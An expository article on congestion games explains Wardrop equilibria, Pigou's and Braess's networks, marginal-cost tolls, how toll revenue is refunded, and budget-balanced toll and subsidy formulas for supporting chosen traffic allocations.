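# Budget-balanced tolls and subsidies in congestion games

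## Why selfish choices cause excess congestion, and what balancing a budget means

A congestion game models agents who slow each other down by sharing resources. Each agent picks one or more resources, such as roads on a drive to work or links in a computer network, and the delay on each resource depends on how many agents use it. When every agent picks what is best for themselves, the group usually loses more time than necessary. A planner can try to reduce this loss by charging tolls on some choices and paying subsidies on others. The scheme is budget-balanced if the tolls exactly cover the subsidies, so that it needs no outside funds and leaves the agents as a group no poorer.

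### The model

In a road network, a route is a chain of roads from an origin to a destination. Each road has a cost, usually travel time, which never falls as more agents use it. The cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its roads.

Most of the theory assumes a "nonatomic" population, a continuum of agents so large that no single agent's choice changes anyone's cost. Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, reaches the continuum by starting with n agents and letting a road's cost depend on the fraction of them who take it. One agent changes that fraction by 1/n, which goes to zero as n grows, so in the limit each agent can treat the traffic as given.

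An equilibrium is an allocation of agents to routes in which no agent can lower their own cost by switching. With a continuum of agents, an allocation is an equilibrium exactly when all the routes in use cost the same and no unused route costs less. J. G. Wardrop stated this condition formally in 1952, so traffic researchers call these allocations Wardrop equilibria. The total cost of an allocation is the sum, over all routes, of each route's cost times the share of agents on it. The social optimum is the allocation that minimizes this total.

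Equilibria always exist in this model, and Roughgarden (2007) proves in *Routing Games* that all equilibria of a given game have the same total cost. They can differ in how traffic is split, but only across roads whose cost is constant over the range where their traffic differs. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games as a Function of the Demand* (2019) notes that if costs strictly increase with use, the traffic on each road is also the same in every equilibrium.

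### Pigou's two roads

The standard example comes from the British economist Arthur Pigou, who described it informally in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Two roads connect two towns. The first is short but narrow, and costs x when a share x of the agents use it. The second is long and wide, and always costs 1.

At equilibrium everyone takes the narrow road. As long as anyone is on the wide road, the narrow road's cost is below 1, so agents on the wide road can save time by switching. The switching stops only at x = 1, where every agent bears a cost of 1 and the total cost is 1.

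A planner could do better. With a share x on the narrow road, the total cost is

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1,

which reaches its lowest value, 3/4, at x = 1/2. But an even split cannot last without some intervention. Agents on the wide road pay 1 and can see a road that costs 1/2.

Selfish choices cause excess congestion because agents have no reason to consider the delay they impose on others. Suppose 80 percent of the agents are already on the narrow road. One more agent who joins them has a travel time of 0.8, which is 0.2 less than on the wide road. But that agent also slows everyone already there, and those small delays add up to another 0.8, four times the time saved. In general, when a fraction x of the agents use the narrow road, one more adds 2x to the group's total travel time but experiences only x of it. Sending that agent by the wide road would add 1, so the narrow road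 is the worse choice for the group once x exceeds 1/2.

The price of anarchy is the worst-case ratio of total cost at equilibrium to total cost at the social optimum, so a ratio of 1 means no loss. In Pigou's network it is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3. Roughgarden shows that no network of any size or shape has a higher ratio when costs are straight-line functions of traffic. Steeper costs can produce higher ratios. If the narrow road costs x¹⁰ instead of x, all agents still take it at equilibrium, while the optimum diverts about a fifth of them and lowers the total cost to roughly 0.28, for a ratio of about 3.5. The ratio grows without limit as the power increases.

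On Pigou's roads, no agent is worse off at the optimum than at equilibrium. Half the agents still have a travel time of 1, and the other half's travel time falls to 1/2. In other networks, the optimum can make some agents worse off. *Social Optimality and Cooperation in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Milchtaich, 2002) gives a network of four roads in which every trip takes 10 minutes at equilibrium. The optimum cuts the average to 9.1 minutes, but any agent who leaves the equilibrium route to make this possible travels for at least 10.1 minutes. Those agents have a reason to refuse unless someone compensates them.

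### What selfish switching minimises

In 1973 Robert Rosenthal proved that a congestion game with finitely many agents of equal size has a potential function. This is a function of the whole allocation. When any one agent switches, the function changes by exactly as much as that agent's cost.

For each road, the potential function adds up the cost to each user if the road had one user, two users, and so on up to the actual number. It then sums these totals over all the roads. An agent who leaves a road with five users removes the fifth term, which is that agent's cost there. Joining a road with two users adds a third term, which is the agent's new cost. So every selfish switch lowers the potential. Since there are finitely many allocations, the switching must stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium.

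For a continuum of agents an integral takes the place of the sum. Martin Beckmann and two co-authors had worked out this version in 1956, well before Rosenthal's paper, and in it an allocation is an equilibrium exactly when it minimises the potential. On Pigou's roads the potential is

x²/2 + (1 − x).

Its slope is x − 1, the cost of the narrow road minus the cost of the wide one. This is the change in an agent's cost when it moves from the wide road to the narrow one, and it is negative until x reaches 1.

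| Share on the narrow road | Cost of the narrow road | Potential | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.781 | 0.813 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.531 | 0.813 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Up to the even split, switching lowers both quantities. Past it the potential keeps falling while total cost climbs back to where it began.

If we imagine the agents entering the narrow road one at a time, the potential is the sum of their costs, each measured at the congestion that agent meets on arrival. Total cost is the sum with every agent's cost measured at the final congestion, so it also includes the delay that later arrivals impose on earlier ones, which selfish agents ignore.

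Comparing the two functions also gives a simple bound on how inefficient the equilibrium can be. With straight-line costs, total cost is always between the potential and twice the potential. The equilibrium has the lowest potential of any allocation, including the optimum, so its total cost is at most twice the optimal total. Roughgarden uses a finer argument to lower this factor from 2 to 4/3.

### Adding money

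A transfer is a payment attached to a choice, called a toll when the agent pays it and a subsidy when the agent receives it. To predict how agents respond, we need to combine time and money, usually by assuming that everyone trades the two at the same rate. Arieli (2014), in *Transfer Implementation in Congestion Games*, sets the rate at one unit of money for one unit of time. Agents then compare routes by travel time plus toll or minus subsidy, and the equilibrium test uses this sum in place of travel time but is otherwise unchanged.

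The social optimum leaves out transfers because they only move money around, which is fair if the money stays with someone whose welfare counts. With a toll of 1/2 on Pigou's narrow road, both roads cost 1 at the even split, so the split is an equilibrium and saves 1/4 in travel time. But every agent still bears a cost of 1, the same as before the toll. The planner collects the whole gain as revenue, and if the planner wastes it, the agents have gained nothing. Naroditskiy and Steinberg, in *Maximizing social welfare in congestion games via redistribution*, start from the same difficulty, that pricing can lead to efficient use of a congested resource but the surplus it collects reduces the group's welfare.

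A toll can leave everyone worse off if the planner keeps the revenue. Milchtaich's second example can be read as two bridges over a river, with three quarters of the agents living near the left bridge and the rest near the right. Without tolls, the first group travels for 7 minutes and the second for 3. The average is lowest when a few people from the left cross on the right, and a toll worth 3 minutes on the left bridge achieves this. Counting the toll as time, the totals rise to 9.5 minutes for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller. An equal refund to everyone lowers them to about 7.4 and 1.4. The average is then slightly lower than without tolls (5.94 instead of 6), but the larger group still does worse than with no toll. Returning the money keeps the gain among the agents, and how the planner divides the refund determines who gets it.

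### Three meanings of a balanced budget

Writers on this subject use "balanced" for three different conditions, and a scheme can meet one of them and fail the others.

Arieli describes a scheme for Pigou's two roads that is *balanced at the target*, meaning that the tolls exactly cover the subsidies at the allocation the planner wants. It puts a toll of 1/4 on the narrow road and a subsidy of 1/4 on the wide one. At the target, an even split, both roads cost 3/4 and nobody wants to move. If a share x of the agents takes the narrow road, the planner's balance is (2x − 1)/4, which is a surplus of 1/4 if everyone is there and a deficit of 0.1 if only 30 percent are. Arieli regards the risk of a shortfall away from the target as a serious weakness, because agents who adjust their routes by trial and error may take a while to reach the target, and the planner has to fund the scheme in the meantime.

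A scheme is *balanced in every state* if its transfers add up to zero whatever the agents do. On Pigou's roads, the planner can achieve this by keeping the toll at 1/4 and sharing the revenue equally among the agents on the wide road. At the even split, each of them still receives 1/4. If only 30 percent of the agents pay the toll, the other 70 percent get about 0.11 each. The planner never faces a shortfall, but the agents bear the risk because their subsidy shrinks when few people pay.

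The third condition, *balanced in expectation*, applies when agents know things that the planner does not, such as how badly each of them needs the faster road. Transfers then have to add up to zero only on average over the possible values of that private information. Suppose that, depending on this information, either 60 or 40 percent of the agents take the narrow road, with equal chances. Arieli's fixed toll and subsidy would produce a surplus of 0.05 in the first case and a deficit of 0.05 in the second, which average to zero.

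If a budget balances only on average, someone outside the group has to cover the deficits that still occur. In *Optimal private good allocation*, Drexl and Kleiner (2015) study the sale of a single object between two people. They call requiring no deficit in every case "considerably stronger" than requiring none on average. They think the weaker requirement makes sense if there is insurance or a designer with unlimited liability, but often there is neither. Cavallo, in *Efficient Mechanisms with Risky Participation*, adds that conditions on averages suit parties who are neutral towards risk, while real people often mind a loss much more than they enjoy an equal gain. The conditions in both papers rule out only deficits, so the planner can keep a surplus, which strict budget balance would also rule out.

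### Where the simple model stops

The results so far depend heavily on three assumptions, one of which is that drivers form a continuum. Sakos reworks Pigou's example with n drivers, a narrow road whose cost to each driver equals the number of drivers on it, and a wide road whose cost is always n. For ten drivers, everyone on the narrow road is an equilibrium with a total cost of 100. Nine on the narrow road and one on the wide road is also an equilibrium, with a total of 91, because the tenth driver faces a cost of 10 either way. The optimum is 75. A finite game can thus have several equilibria with different total costs, and with straight-line costs and agents of equal size, the price of anarchy can reach 5/2. Transfers are also harder to design in a finite game, because an agent who switches changes the congestion and therefore any toll that depends on it.

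The model also assumes that everyone trades money for time at the same rate. If some drivers would pay far more than others to save a minute, the same toll deters some and barely affects others. "Lowest total cost" also becomes ambiguous, because the allocation that saves the most minutes may not be the one whose time savings are worth the most money.

Finally, the planner in these examples knows everything needed to compute the optimum. If the planner has to ask the agents for this information, they have a reason to misreport it, because their answers affect what they pay. Drexl and Kleiner start from a result Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont published in 1979, which shows that, in general, no scheme can at once make honest reporting best for each agent whatever the others report, always choose the efficient allocation, and balance its budget.

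## Charging each user for the delay imposed on others

The most direct remedy for selfish route choice is to charge drivers for the delay they cause others. Economists call this charge a marginal-cost toll, or a Pigouvian toll after Arthur Pigou. Anyone who knows how the delay on a road depends on its traffic can calculate it.

### Deriving the toll

Suppose x agents use a road and each bears a cost of c(x). Their total cost is x · c(x). The slope of this total is the extra cost to the whole group when one more agent joins:

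c(x) + x · c′(x).

The first term is the newcomer's own travel time. The second multiplies c′(x), the delay that one more user adds for each person on the road, by x, the number of people delayed. The newcomer already bears the first term, so a toll of x · c′(x) makes them bear the whole sum.

Suppose 1,000 drivers use a road, each takes 20 minutes, and one more driver would slow each of them by a hundredth of a minute. The new driver spends 20 minutes on the road and delays the others by a total of 10 minutes. The right toll is the amount of money drivers consider equal to 10 minutes. On a route with several roads, the tolls add up, as the travel times do.

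At the social optimum, moving a few drivers from one route to another cannot lower the total cost. Every route in use therefore has the same marginal cost, and no unused route has a lower one. This is Wardrop's equilibrium condition with marginal cost in place of travel time. Drivers who pay the toll compare routes by marginal cost, so the optimum is an equilibrium for them.

The potential function gives the same result. Without tolls, each road contributes the area under its cost curve from zero to its traffic, x. With tolls, it contributes the area under c(z) + z · c′(z). That expression is the slope of z · c(z), so the area is x · c(x), the road's total cost. The potential of the tolled game is therefore the total cost across all roads. On Pigou's roads, the potential changes from x²/2 + (1 − x) to x² + (1 − x), and selfish switching now stops at the even split instead of continuing past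 it. Arieli credits the economist William Sandholm with toll schemes that work this way, and assumes that total cost is strictly convex, so it has a single lowest point and no other dips where agents could get stuck.

The toll in this argument varies with traffic. A planner can also compute the optimum in advance and fix each toll at the value it would have there. *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2005) uses fixed tolls, and the optimum is again an equilibrium. On Pigou's narrow road the varying toll is x and the fixed toll is 1/2, so the two are equal when traffic splits evenly.

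The fixed and varying tolls have different effects if conditions change. Suppose repairs cut the travel time on the wide road from 1 to 0.6. The best share for the narrow road is then 0.3, and the varying toll still produces it, because drivers stop joining when 2x reaches 0.6. The fixed toll of 1/2 is now too high and leaves only a tenth of the drivers on the narrow road. Total travel time is then 0.55 instead of 0.51, though still below the 0.60 without a toll.

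### From Pigou's carts to whole networks

Pigou's account of the two roads is a single paragraph, which McDonald (2013) reprints in full in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*. Pigou wrote that moving a few carts off the busier road could greatly help those that stayed, so he recommended "a rightly chosen measure of differential taxation" against that road, but he gave no formula for choosing it. McDonald argues that Pigou was not trying to make a point about traffic, since the paragraph was part of an argument that competitive industries with rising costs produce too much, and Pigou left congestion out of his many examples of people harming third parties.

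In 1924 the economist Frank Knight attacked that argument by asking what would happen if somebody owned the narrow road. With the travel times used here, an owner who wants x drivers can charge each of them 1 − x, the time they save by avoiding the wide road. Revenue is x(1 − x), which is highest at x = 1/2, where the toll is 1/2. A profit-seeking owner therefore picks the marginal-cost toll without state intervention. This works because the wide road always takes time 1, which limits what the owner can charge.

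Pigou dropped the example from his second edition. According to McDonald, it came back into use only in 1954, when the transport economist A. A. Walters argued for tolls based on it. Walters suggested a special licence for driving in central London between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., and London introduced almost exactly that in 2003.

The general theory came from Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (1955), published as a book in 1956. It covers networks with many roads, origins and destinations, and lets the number of trips depend on the cost of a trip, so people can stay at home. Its rule, as quoted by Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004) in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten’s Studies*, is to charge everyone "a toll equal to his contribution to the total cost of others", which is x · c′(x). The book's introduction, as excerpted by Mahmassani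 (2003) in *Beyond Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten’s Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, presents these tolls as a "hypothetical proposition".

They were hypothetical partly because the rule puts a toll on every congested road. If some roads stay free, a toll elsewhere pushes drivers onto the free roads, where they delay other people, and the best toll has to account for that added delay. In McDonald's numerical examples, the best toll on a road that competes with a congested free road is only about 25 to 45 percent of what it would be if both roads had tolls.

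McDonald notes, though, that a toll on one of two congested roads is enough if the number of trips is fixed. Drivers then choose only between the roads, so only the difference between the two tolls matters. If people can also stay at home, the level of the tolls matters too.

Most real congestion tolls are simpler than the ones in theory. In *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing*, Jalota, Di and Elmachtoub (2026) observe that London, New York and the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge have mostly relied on flat charges, because tolls that change with traffic minute by minute need a lot of equipment and are hard for drivers to understand. In their simulations of the bridge and of New York's toll zone, a flat toll chosen to maximize revenue usually kept total cost within 8 to 25 percent of the minimum, although the gap widened when public transport was a poor substitute for driving.

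### Who gets the gain

On Pigou's roads, the whole gain of 1/4 ends up as revenue and every agent still bears a cost of 1, because the toll, like the one Knight's owner charges, equals the time that the narrow road saves each driver who takes it.

Arieli's working paper mistakenly gives a toll of 2x and an average cost of 5/4 for this network. The full marginal cost is 2x, but drivers already bear half of it as travel time. A toll of 2x would raise the cost of the narrow road to 3x, and only a third of the drivers would use it.

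Making the payment voluntary does not help drivers on these roads. Li, Skopalik and Uetz (2026), in *Selfish routing games with priority lanes*, study networks where every road offers a free regular service and a paid priority service whose users go first. With straight-line costs, they prove that a priority fee equal to the marginal-cost toll leads to the social optimum. On Pigou's narrow road the fee would be 1/2, and every driver there would pay it. Anyone who declined would wait behind all the others and have a travel time of 1 instead of 1/2, so the added travel time would equal the fee saved.

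### When the money does not come back

Cole and colleagues ask how a planner should set tolls that are not refunded to users. Refunds may be impractical, or impossible if the toll is something like a deliberate delay. Cole and colleagues therefore measure each user's cost as travel time plus toll. Their theorems cover traffic with one origin and one destination, and assume that everyone trades time for money at the same rate.

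Cole and colleagues prove that when each road's cost is a linear function of its traffic, ax + b, users' total cost, including tolls, is never lower under marginal-cost tolls than at the equilibrium without tolls. Since all users in such a network bear the same cost, the tolls cannot make any of them better off.

The proof compares the tolled equilibrium with an untolled one that has twice the traffic. On a road with cost ax + b, the toll is ax, so each driver bears 2ax + b in total. Without the toll, a driver would bear the same amount if twice as many people used the road. The two equilibria therefore cost each driver the same, and extra traffic never lowers the equilibrium cost.

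The toll can leave users much worse off. Suppose there are two identical roads, each with delay x when a fraction x of the traffic uses it. Without a toll, traffic splits evenly, which is already optimal, and every driver has a delay of 1/2. The formula still charges each driver a toll of 1/2, which doubles their total of delay plus toll without changing anyone's route.

The theorem also holds when every road's cost has the form axᵖ + b with the same power p, which includes the version of Pigou's example with a cost of x¹⁰. Cole and colleagues found networks where marginal-cost tolls help users even when the toll money is not returned to them, but the costs in these networks rise almost in steps, and they call their example contrived. They left open whether this could happen with the more usual convex costs, which rise more and more steeply as traffic grows.

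Other tolls can help even if nobody returns the money. Cole and colleagues illustrate this with Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes everyone slower. Two routes lead from an origin to a destination. The first starts with a road whose delay is x, the fraction of drivers using it, and ends with a road whose delay is always 1. The second has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. A shortcut with no delay joins the midpoints, so drivers can use both of the x roads and avoid the other two. At equilibrium everyone does this, and each driver's delay is 1 + 1 = 2.

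A toll of 1/2 on the shortcut is enough to empty it. Half the drivers then take each route, everyone's travel time falls to 3/2, and nobody pays the toll. Marginal-cost tolls produce the same traffic, but they charge every driver 1/2 for using an x road, which brings each driver's travel time plus toll back up to 2.

Cole and colleagues prove that, with straight-line costs, some optimal set of unreturned tolls leaves every road either free of charge or empty, so a planner could do equally well by closing the empty roads. With these costs, no set of tolls can lower users' costs by more than a factor of 4/3, which the toll on Braess's shortcut achieves. With other kinds of costs, tolls can outperform closures by a factor of up to half the number of junctions in the network.

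Finding the best tolls is computationally hard, even with straight-line costs. Unless P = NP (that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve), no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cost within a factor of 4/3 − ε of the best possible, for any ε > 0. Charging no tolls already guarantees a factor of 4/3, so under the same assumption no polynomial-time algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee than charging nothing.

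The proof encodes a known hard problem in a road network. Given two starting points and two end points, the problem is to decide whether a path can join each pair without the two paths meeting. Cole and colleagues add a few congestible roads around an arbitrary network so that suitable tolls can bring the cost down to 3/2 if such paths exist, but no tolls can bring it below 2 if they do not. An algorithm with a guarantee better than 4/3 could distinguish these cases and therefore solve the original problem.

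This difficulty arises only because the tolls count as a loss. If users get the money back, the planner only needs to minimize travel time. With straight-line costs, this is a convex problem that computers can solve efficiently, and the formula then gives the tolls.

### Returning the money equally

The simplest way to return the money is to divide the revenue equally among the whole population, which Cole and colleagues call a "lump-sum refund". In a continuum, one agent's toll is a negligible part of the revenue, so no agent can change their own refund by switching routes. The refund therefore lowers the cost of every route by the same amount and leaves traffic unchanged. With only ten agents this would not quite hold, because an agent who paid a toll would get a tenth of it back.

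On Pigou's roads, drivers on the narrow road pay 1/2 and those on the wide road pay nothing. Everyone gets back 1/4, which leaves each driver with a total cost of 3/4, counting both delay and net payment. The net payments are the same as in Arieli's scheme from the previous section, where the toll and subsidy of 1/4 balance at the target.

If everyone has the same origin, destination and value of time, refunding the toll revenue in equal shares leaves no one worse off than without the toll. At equilibrium, with or without a toll, all agents bear the same total cost of travel time and toll. After the refund, each agent's cost is therefore the average travel time at the optimum, which cannot exceed the average at the untolled equilibrium.

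| Network | Cost per agent without tolls | With marginal-cost tolls, money kept | With the same tolls and an equal refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigou's two roads | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Braess's network | 2 | 2 | 3/2 |
| Two identical roads | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The guarantee fails when groups have access to different roads, as with the two bridges, where the larger group was worse off even after the refund. Such cases are one reason the revenue is contentious. *Do Economists Reach A Conclusion on Road Pricing?*, a survey of the literature, finds strong agreement that cities should price scarce road space, but much disagreement over how to use any excess revenue and whether to compensate people who lose. New York puts its toll revenue into public transport, as Jalota and colleagues note, so drivers there get back only what better transport is worth to them.

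An equal refund must also go to people who do not travel. Suppose there is one road, with cost x, and every trip is worth 1 to the traveler. Staying home means giving up that 1, so it is equivalent to taking Pigou's wide road, and a toll of 1/2 keeps half the population at home. If the planner shares the revenue among drivers only, each driver pays 1/2 and gets 1/2 back, so the toll has no effect and everyone drives.

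With two roads, a refund for travellers can subsidise trips that are not worth making. Suppose everyone in Pigou's example always travels, and a second group of the same size values a trip at only 0.9 per person. With a toll of 1/2 on the narrow road and no refund, either road costs 1, so the second group stays at home. This is efficient, because an extra trip on the wide road costs 1 and is worth 0.9. Sharing the revenue among both groups, whether or not they travel, gives each person 1/8 and changes nobody's decision.

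Now suppose only travellers receive the refund. If the first group alone travelled, each member would get 1/4, and the net cost of a trip would fall to 3/4. That is low enough to attract the second group, whose members take the wide road. As they join, the refund shrinks to 1/8 per traveller, but the net cost is still 0.875, so all of them travel. They receive the same 1/8 that they could have had at home, but now they make a trip that costs 0.1 more than it is worth to them. Their trips cancel 0.1 of the 0.25 that the toll had saved.

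## A formula for tolls and subsidies that support a chosen allocation

A planner can set the net payments directly, as in Arieli's example of a fixed toll and subsidy on Pigou's roads, instead of charging marginal-cost tolls and refunding the revenue. When routes are separate and agents are identical, a short formula gives the payments that support any split of traffic, whether or not it is the social optimum.

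### Deriving the formula

Suppose several routes with no road in common connect one origin to one destination. Every agent makes the trip and values one unit of time at one unit of money. The planner chooses a target allocation that puts a share sᵢ of the agents on route i, which gives that route a travel time of cᵢ. The planner must then set a transfer tᵢ for each route, positive for a toll and negative for a subsidy.

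At equilibrium all used routes must cost the same after transfers, so cᵢ + tᵢ equals the same number K on each of them. To find K, average both sides over the agents. If the budget balances at the target, the transfers average to zero, so K is the average travel time there, c̄ = s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + …. The transfer on each used route is therefore

tᵢ = c̄ − cᵢ.

Agents on faster routes pay a toll equal to the time they save relative to the average, and agents on slower routes receive a subsidy equal to the time they lose. No other balanced transfers support the target allocation, because the two conditions determine K, and K determines every transfer.

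If three routes carry 50, 30 and 20 percent of the agents and take 20, 30 and 40 minutes, the average travel time is 0.5 · 20 + 0.3 · 30 + 0.2 · 40 = 27 minutes. The first route gets a toll worth 7 minutes, the second a subsidy worth 3 and the third a subsidy worth 13, so travel time plus the toll or minus the subsidy is 27 minutes for every agent. The toll brings in an average of 3.5 per agent across the population, and the subsidies pay out 0.9 + 2.6 = 3.5.

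Without the balance condition K could be any number, and the planner would have a whole family of schemes that differ only by a constant:

| Cost each agent bears (K) | 20-minute route | 30-minute route | 40-minute route | Revenue per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | −10 | −20 | −7 |
| 27 | +7 | −3 | −13 | 0 |
| 40 | +20 | +10 | 0 | +13 |

The last row is the usual choice when a planner can charge tolls but not pay subsidies. *Computing Network Tolls with Support Constraints* (Harks, Kleinert and colleagues, 2015) studies parallel roads, some of which must stay free. For each of the other roads that is used, the best toll is the travel time on the free roads minus the travel time on that road. A balanced scheme can leave a used road without a toll or subsidy only if that road's travel time equals the average.

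A route that the target allocation leaves unused needs a toll only if agents would otherwise switch to it. If a fourth route takes 22 minutes when empty, a toll of at least 5 keeps agents off it, but if it takes 35 minutes, it needs no toll. Nobody pays these tolls in the target allocation, so they do not affect the budget.

The same reasoning applies to agents who earn money instead of losing time, such as minibus drivers choosing between routes with different earnings. The sign of the formula flips, so each agent pays their own earnings minus the average.

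### Optimal targets

For an even split on Pigou's roads, the average travel time is 3/4, and the formula gives Arieli's toll and subsidy of 1/4.

At any social optimum, the formula equals the marginal-cost toll minus the average marginal-cost toll. To see why, write mᵢ for the marginal-cost toll on route i and m̄ for its average over the agents. At the optimum cᵢ + mᵢ is the same on every used route, so it equals its own average, c̄ + m̄. Rearranging gives

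c̄ − cᵢ = mᵢ − m̄.

The right-hand side is what an agent pays after every agent receives the same refund, so the two schemes lead to the same payments on Pigou's roads.

A planner can calculate c̄ − cᵢ from only the shares and travel times at the target, whereas calculating mᵢ requires the slope of the cost curve. The planner still needs the cost curves to find the optimum, so this is an advantage only if the target is already known.

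For one common family of cost curves, the optimal transfers depend on even less. Colini-Baldeschi, Klimm and Scarsini (2017), in *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls*, consider roads with cost a·xᵝ + b, where b is the travel time on the empty road and the power β is the same everywhere. The U.S. Bureau of Public Roads put forward functions of this kind for traffic models. A route's marginal cost is then (β + 1)·a·xᵝ + b. Since this is equal on all used routes at the optimum, their travel times differ only by β/(β + 1) times the difference in b. The balanced transfer is therefore

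β/(β + 1) × (average empty-road time − the route's own empty-road time).

Pigou's roads have β = 1 and empty-road times of 0 and 1, so their average is 1/2 and the transfers are again a toll of 1/4 and a subsidy of 1/4.

The differences between these transfers do not depend on how many people travel. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that with such costs, one fixed set of tolls makes the optimum the equilibrium at every level of demand. For any cost function outside the family, they find a pair of roads where no fixed tolls achieve this.

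A change in the number of drivers can unbalance the budget even when traffic still divides correctly. If 20 percent more drivers than expected use Pigou's roads, the fixed toll and subsidy still put the right number on the narrow road. The extra drivers all take the wide road and collect the subsidy, which leaves a deficit of 0.05. With 20 percent fewer drivers than expected, there is a surplus of 0.05.

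### Targets other than the optimum

The derivation does not assume that the target is efficient. Bhaskar, Ligett and colleagues (2014), in *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions*, point out that a planner may want to cut traffic near hospitals and schools, or limit every road to some fraction of its capacity, which are aims that travel time alone does not capture.

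Suppose a school stands on Pigou's narrow road and the planner wants only 30 percent of drivers to use it. The average travel time is then 0.3 · 0.3 + 0.7 · 1 = 0.79. The narrow road gets a toll of 0.49 and the wide road a subsidy of 0.21, so each driver's travel time, plus the toll or minus the subsidy, is 0.79. That is more than the 0.75 at the optimum, but less than the 1 with no scheme.

The formula can also support targets that leave drivers worse off. Take two identical roads, each with cost x, and a target of 80 percent of drivers on one and 20 percent on the other. The average cost is 0.68, so drivers on the crowded road receive 0.12 and drivers on the quiet one pay 0.48. Without tolls, they would split evenly and bear 0.5 each. A planner might accept this to keep a road clear for ambulances, but a balanced budget does not mean that drivers gain. With one origin and destination, they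 gain exactly when the target's average travel time is below that of the untolled equilibrium.

### Tolls on road segments

In most networks, routes share roads. Charging by the whole route would require tracking every vehicle, and Stewart and Maher reject it in *Minimal Revenue Network Tolling*, partly on privacy grounds. The alternative is to toll each road segment.

The average-cost formula still applies. On each segment, agents receive a subsidy equal to the segment's travel time at the target allocation, and each agent pays a toll of c̄ on leaving the origin. The net toll on any route is then c̄ minus the route's travel time, so its total cost is c̄.

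Many other segment tolls support the same target, and a set of linear conditions describes them all. For each junction v, let p(v) be the lowest cost of getting there from the origin, counting time and tolls. A segment from u to v, with travel time c and toll τ, must then satisfy

c + τ ≥ p(v) − p(u),

with equality if the segment carries traffic at the target. The target fixes the traffic and therefore c, so only the tolls and the junction costs are unknown, and both enter linearly. Balance adds one more linear equation, that the tolls weighted by traffic sum to zero. Linear programming can then search the set for the tolls that best serve some further aim. Harks and colleagues credit this description, for targets that minimize total travel time, to work from the late 1990s by Bergendorff, Hearn and Ramana and by Larsson and Patriksson.

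In Braess's network, many sets of tolls support the target allocation, which sends half the drivers along each outer route and leaves the shortcut empty. The tolls on each outer route must add up to the same amount, and the shortcut must not offer a saving. A toll of 1/2 on the shortcut alone meets these conditions, and so do the marginal-cost tolls of 1/2 on each congestible road. If the budget must balance, the tolls on each outer route must add up to zero, but the planner can still split them among the segments in many ways.

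Hearn and Ramana called tolls that support the optimum with zero net revenue "Robin Hood" tolls. Stewart and Maher contrast them with minimal-revenue tolls, which raise as little money as possible without subsidizing any road. In the example with three separate routes, taking its target as given, the middle row of the table lists the Robin Hood tolls and the last row lists the minimal-revenue tolls. The name "Robin Hood" can mislead because the money goes from drivers on fast routes to drivers on slow ones, whatever their incomes.

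Planners can also seek revenue neutrality outside the toll system by cutting other taxes. In 2002 Britain's Commission for Integrated Transport suggested marginal-cost charges on all roads, offset by cuts in fuel duty and annual vehicle duty. The vehicle duty cut works much like an equal refund to vehicle owners, because it does not depend on the route. The fuel duty cut makes longer routes relatively cheaper, so the road charges would have to account for it.

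### Arieli's way of reaching zero

Arieli proves that balanced segment tolls exist for every network with one origin, one destination and no cycles. His Lemma 1 states that some set of constant tolls makes the optimum the only equilibrium and sums to zero at the optimum.

The proof starts from nonnegative tolls that support the optimum, such as marginal-cost tolls fixed at their optimal values. Where necessary, the planner raises the tolls on unused segments, which does not change the equilibrium. Every trip uses exactly one segment out of the origin. If the planner lowers the toll by h on each of those segments that carries traffic, every used route becomes cheaper by h. An unused route becomes cheaper by at most h, so no agent has a new reason to switch. Revenue falls by h per agent, so total revenue is zero when h equals the original revenue per agent.

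In Braess's network, the marginal-cost tolls collect 1/2 from each driver. Lowering the tolls on the two segments out of the origin by 1/2 removes the toll from the first congestible road and creates a subsidy of 1/2 on the first leg of the other route. Drivers on that route receive the subsidy and pay it back as a toll on their second leg. A driver who took the shortcut would miss the subsidy but still pay the toll at the end, for a total cost, including travel time, of 3/2, the same as everyone else. The argument doesn't require the target to be optimal, so it works for any target that nonnegative tolls can support.

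It does rely on drivers knowing the travel times. Stewart and Maher study drivers who misjudge them by random amounts, so that some always take a slower route by mistake. In one standard version of this model, the logit model, the tolls on two routes i and j must satisfy

tⱼ − tᵢ = (cᵢ − cⱼ) + (1/θ) · ln(sᵢ/sⱼ),

where θ is higher the better drivers judge. As θ grows the last term vanishes and the average-cost formula returns. With θ = 0.1 per minute, the balanced transfers in the three-route example shrink from +7, −3 and −13 to about +3.6, −1.3 and −7.2, because errors already send some drivers to the slow routes.

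These route tolls may not break down into segment tolls. Stewart and Maher give a nine-junction network with two pairs of routes, where each pair covers the same segments in total. Their formula requires tolls that add up to 48 for one pair and 56 for the other, so no set of segment tolls can produce both. When drivers judge travel times perfectly, this conflict cannot arise on used routes, because the required tolls differ only by travel times, which add up over segments.

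### Which allocations segment tolls can support

Tolls that must be zero or more cannot support every target allocation. Bhaskar and colleagues report that suitable tolls exist for every minimal flow, which is a flow where no other way of serving all the trips puts the same traffic or less on every segment.

If delays strictly increase with traffic, tolls alone can support only minimal flows. At equilibrium everyone is on a cheapest route, so no rearrangement at the same prices can lower the total cost of time and tolls. But if the flow is not minimal, some rearrangement uses less of at least one segment and no more of any other. Every segment with traffic has a positive price, so this rearrangement would lower the total cost, which is a contradiction.

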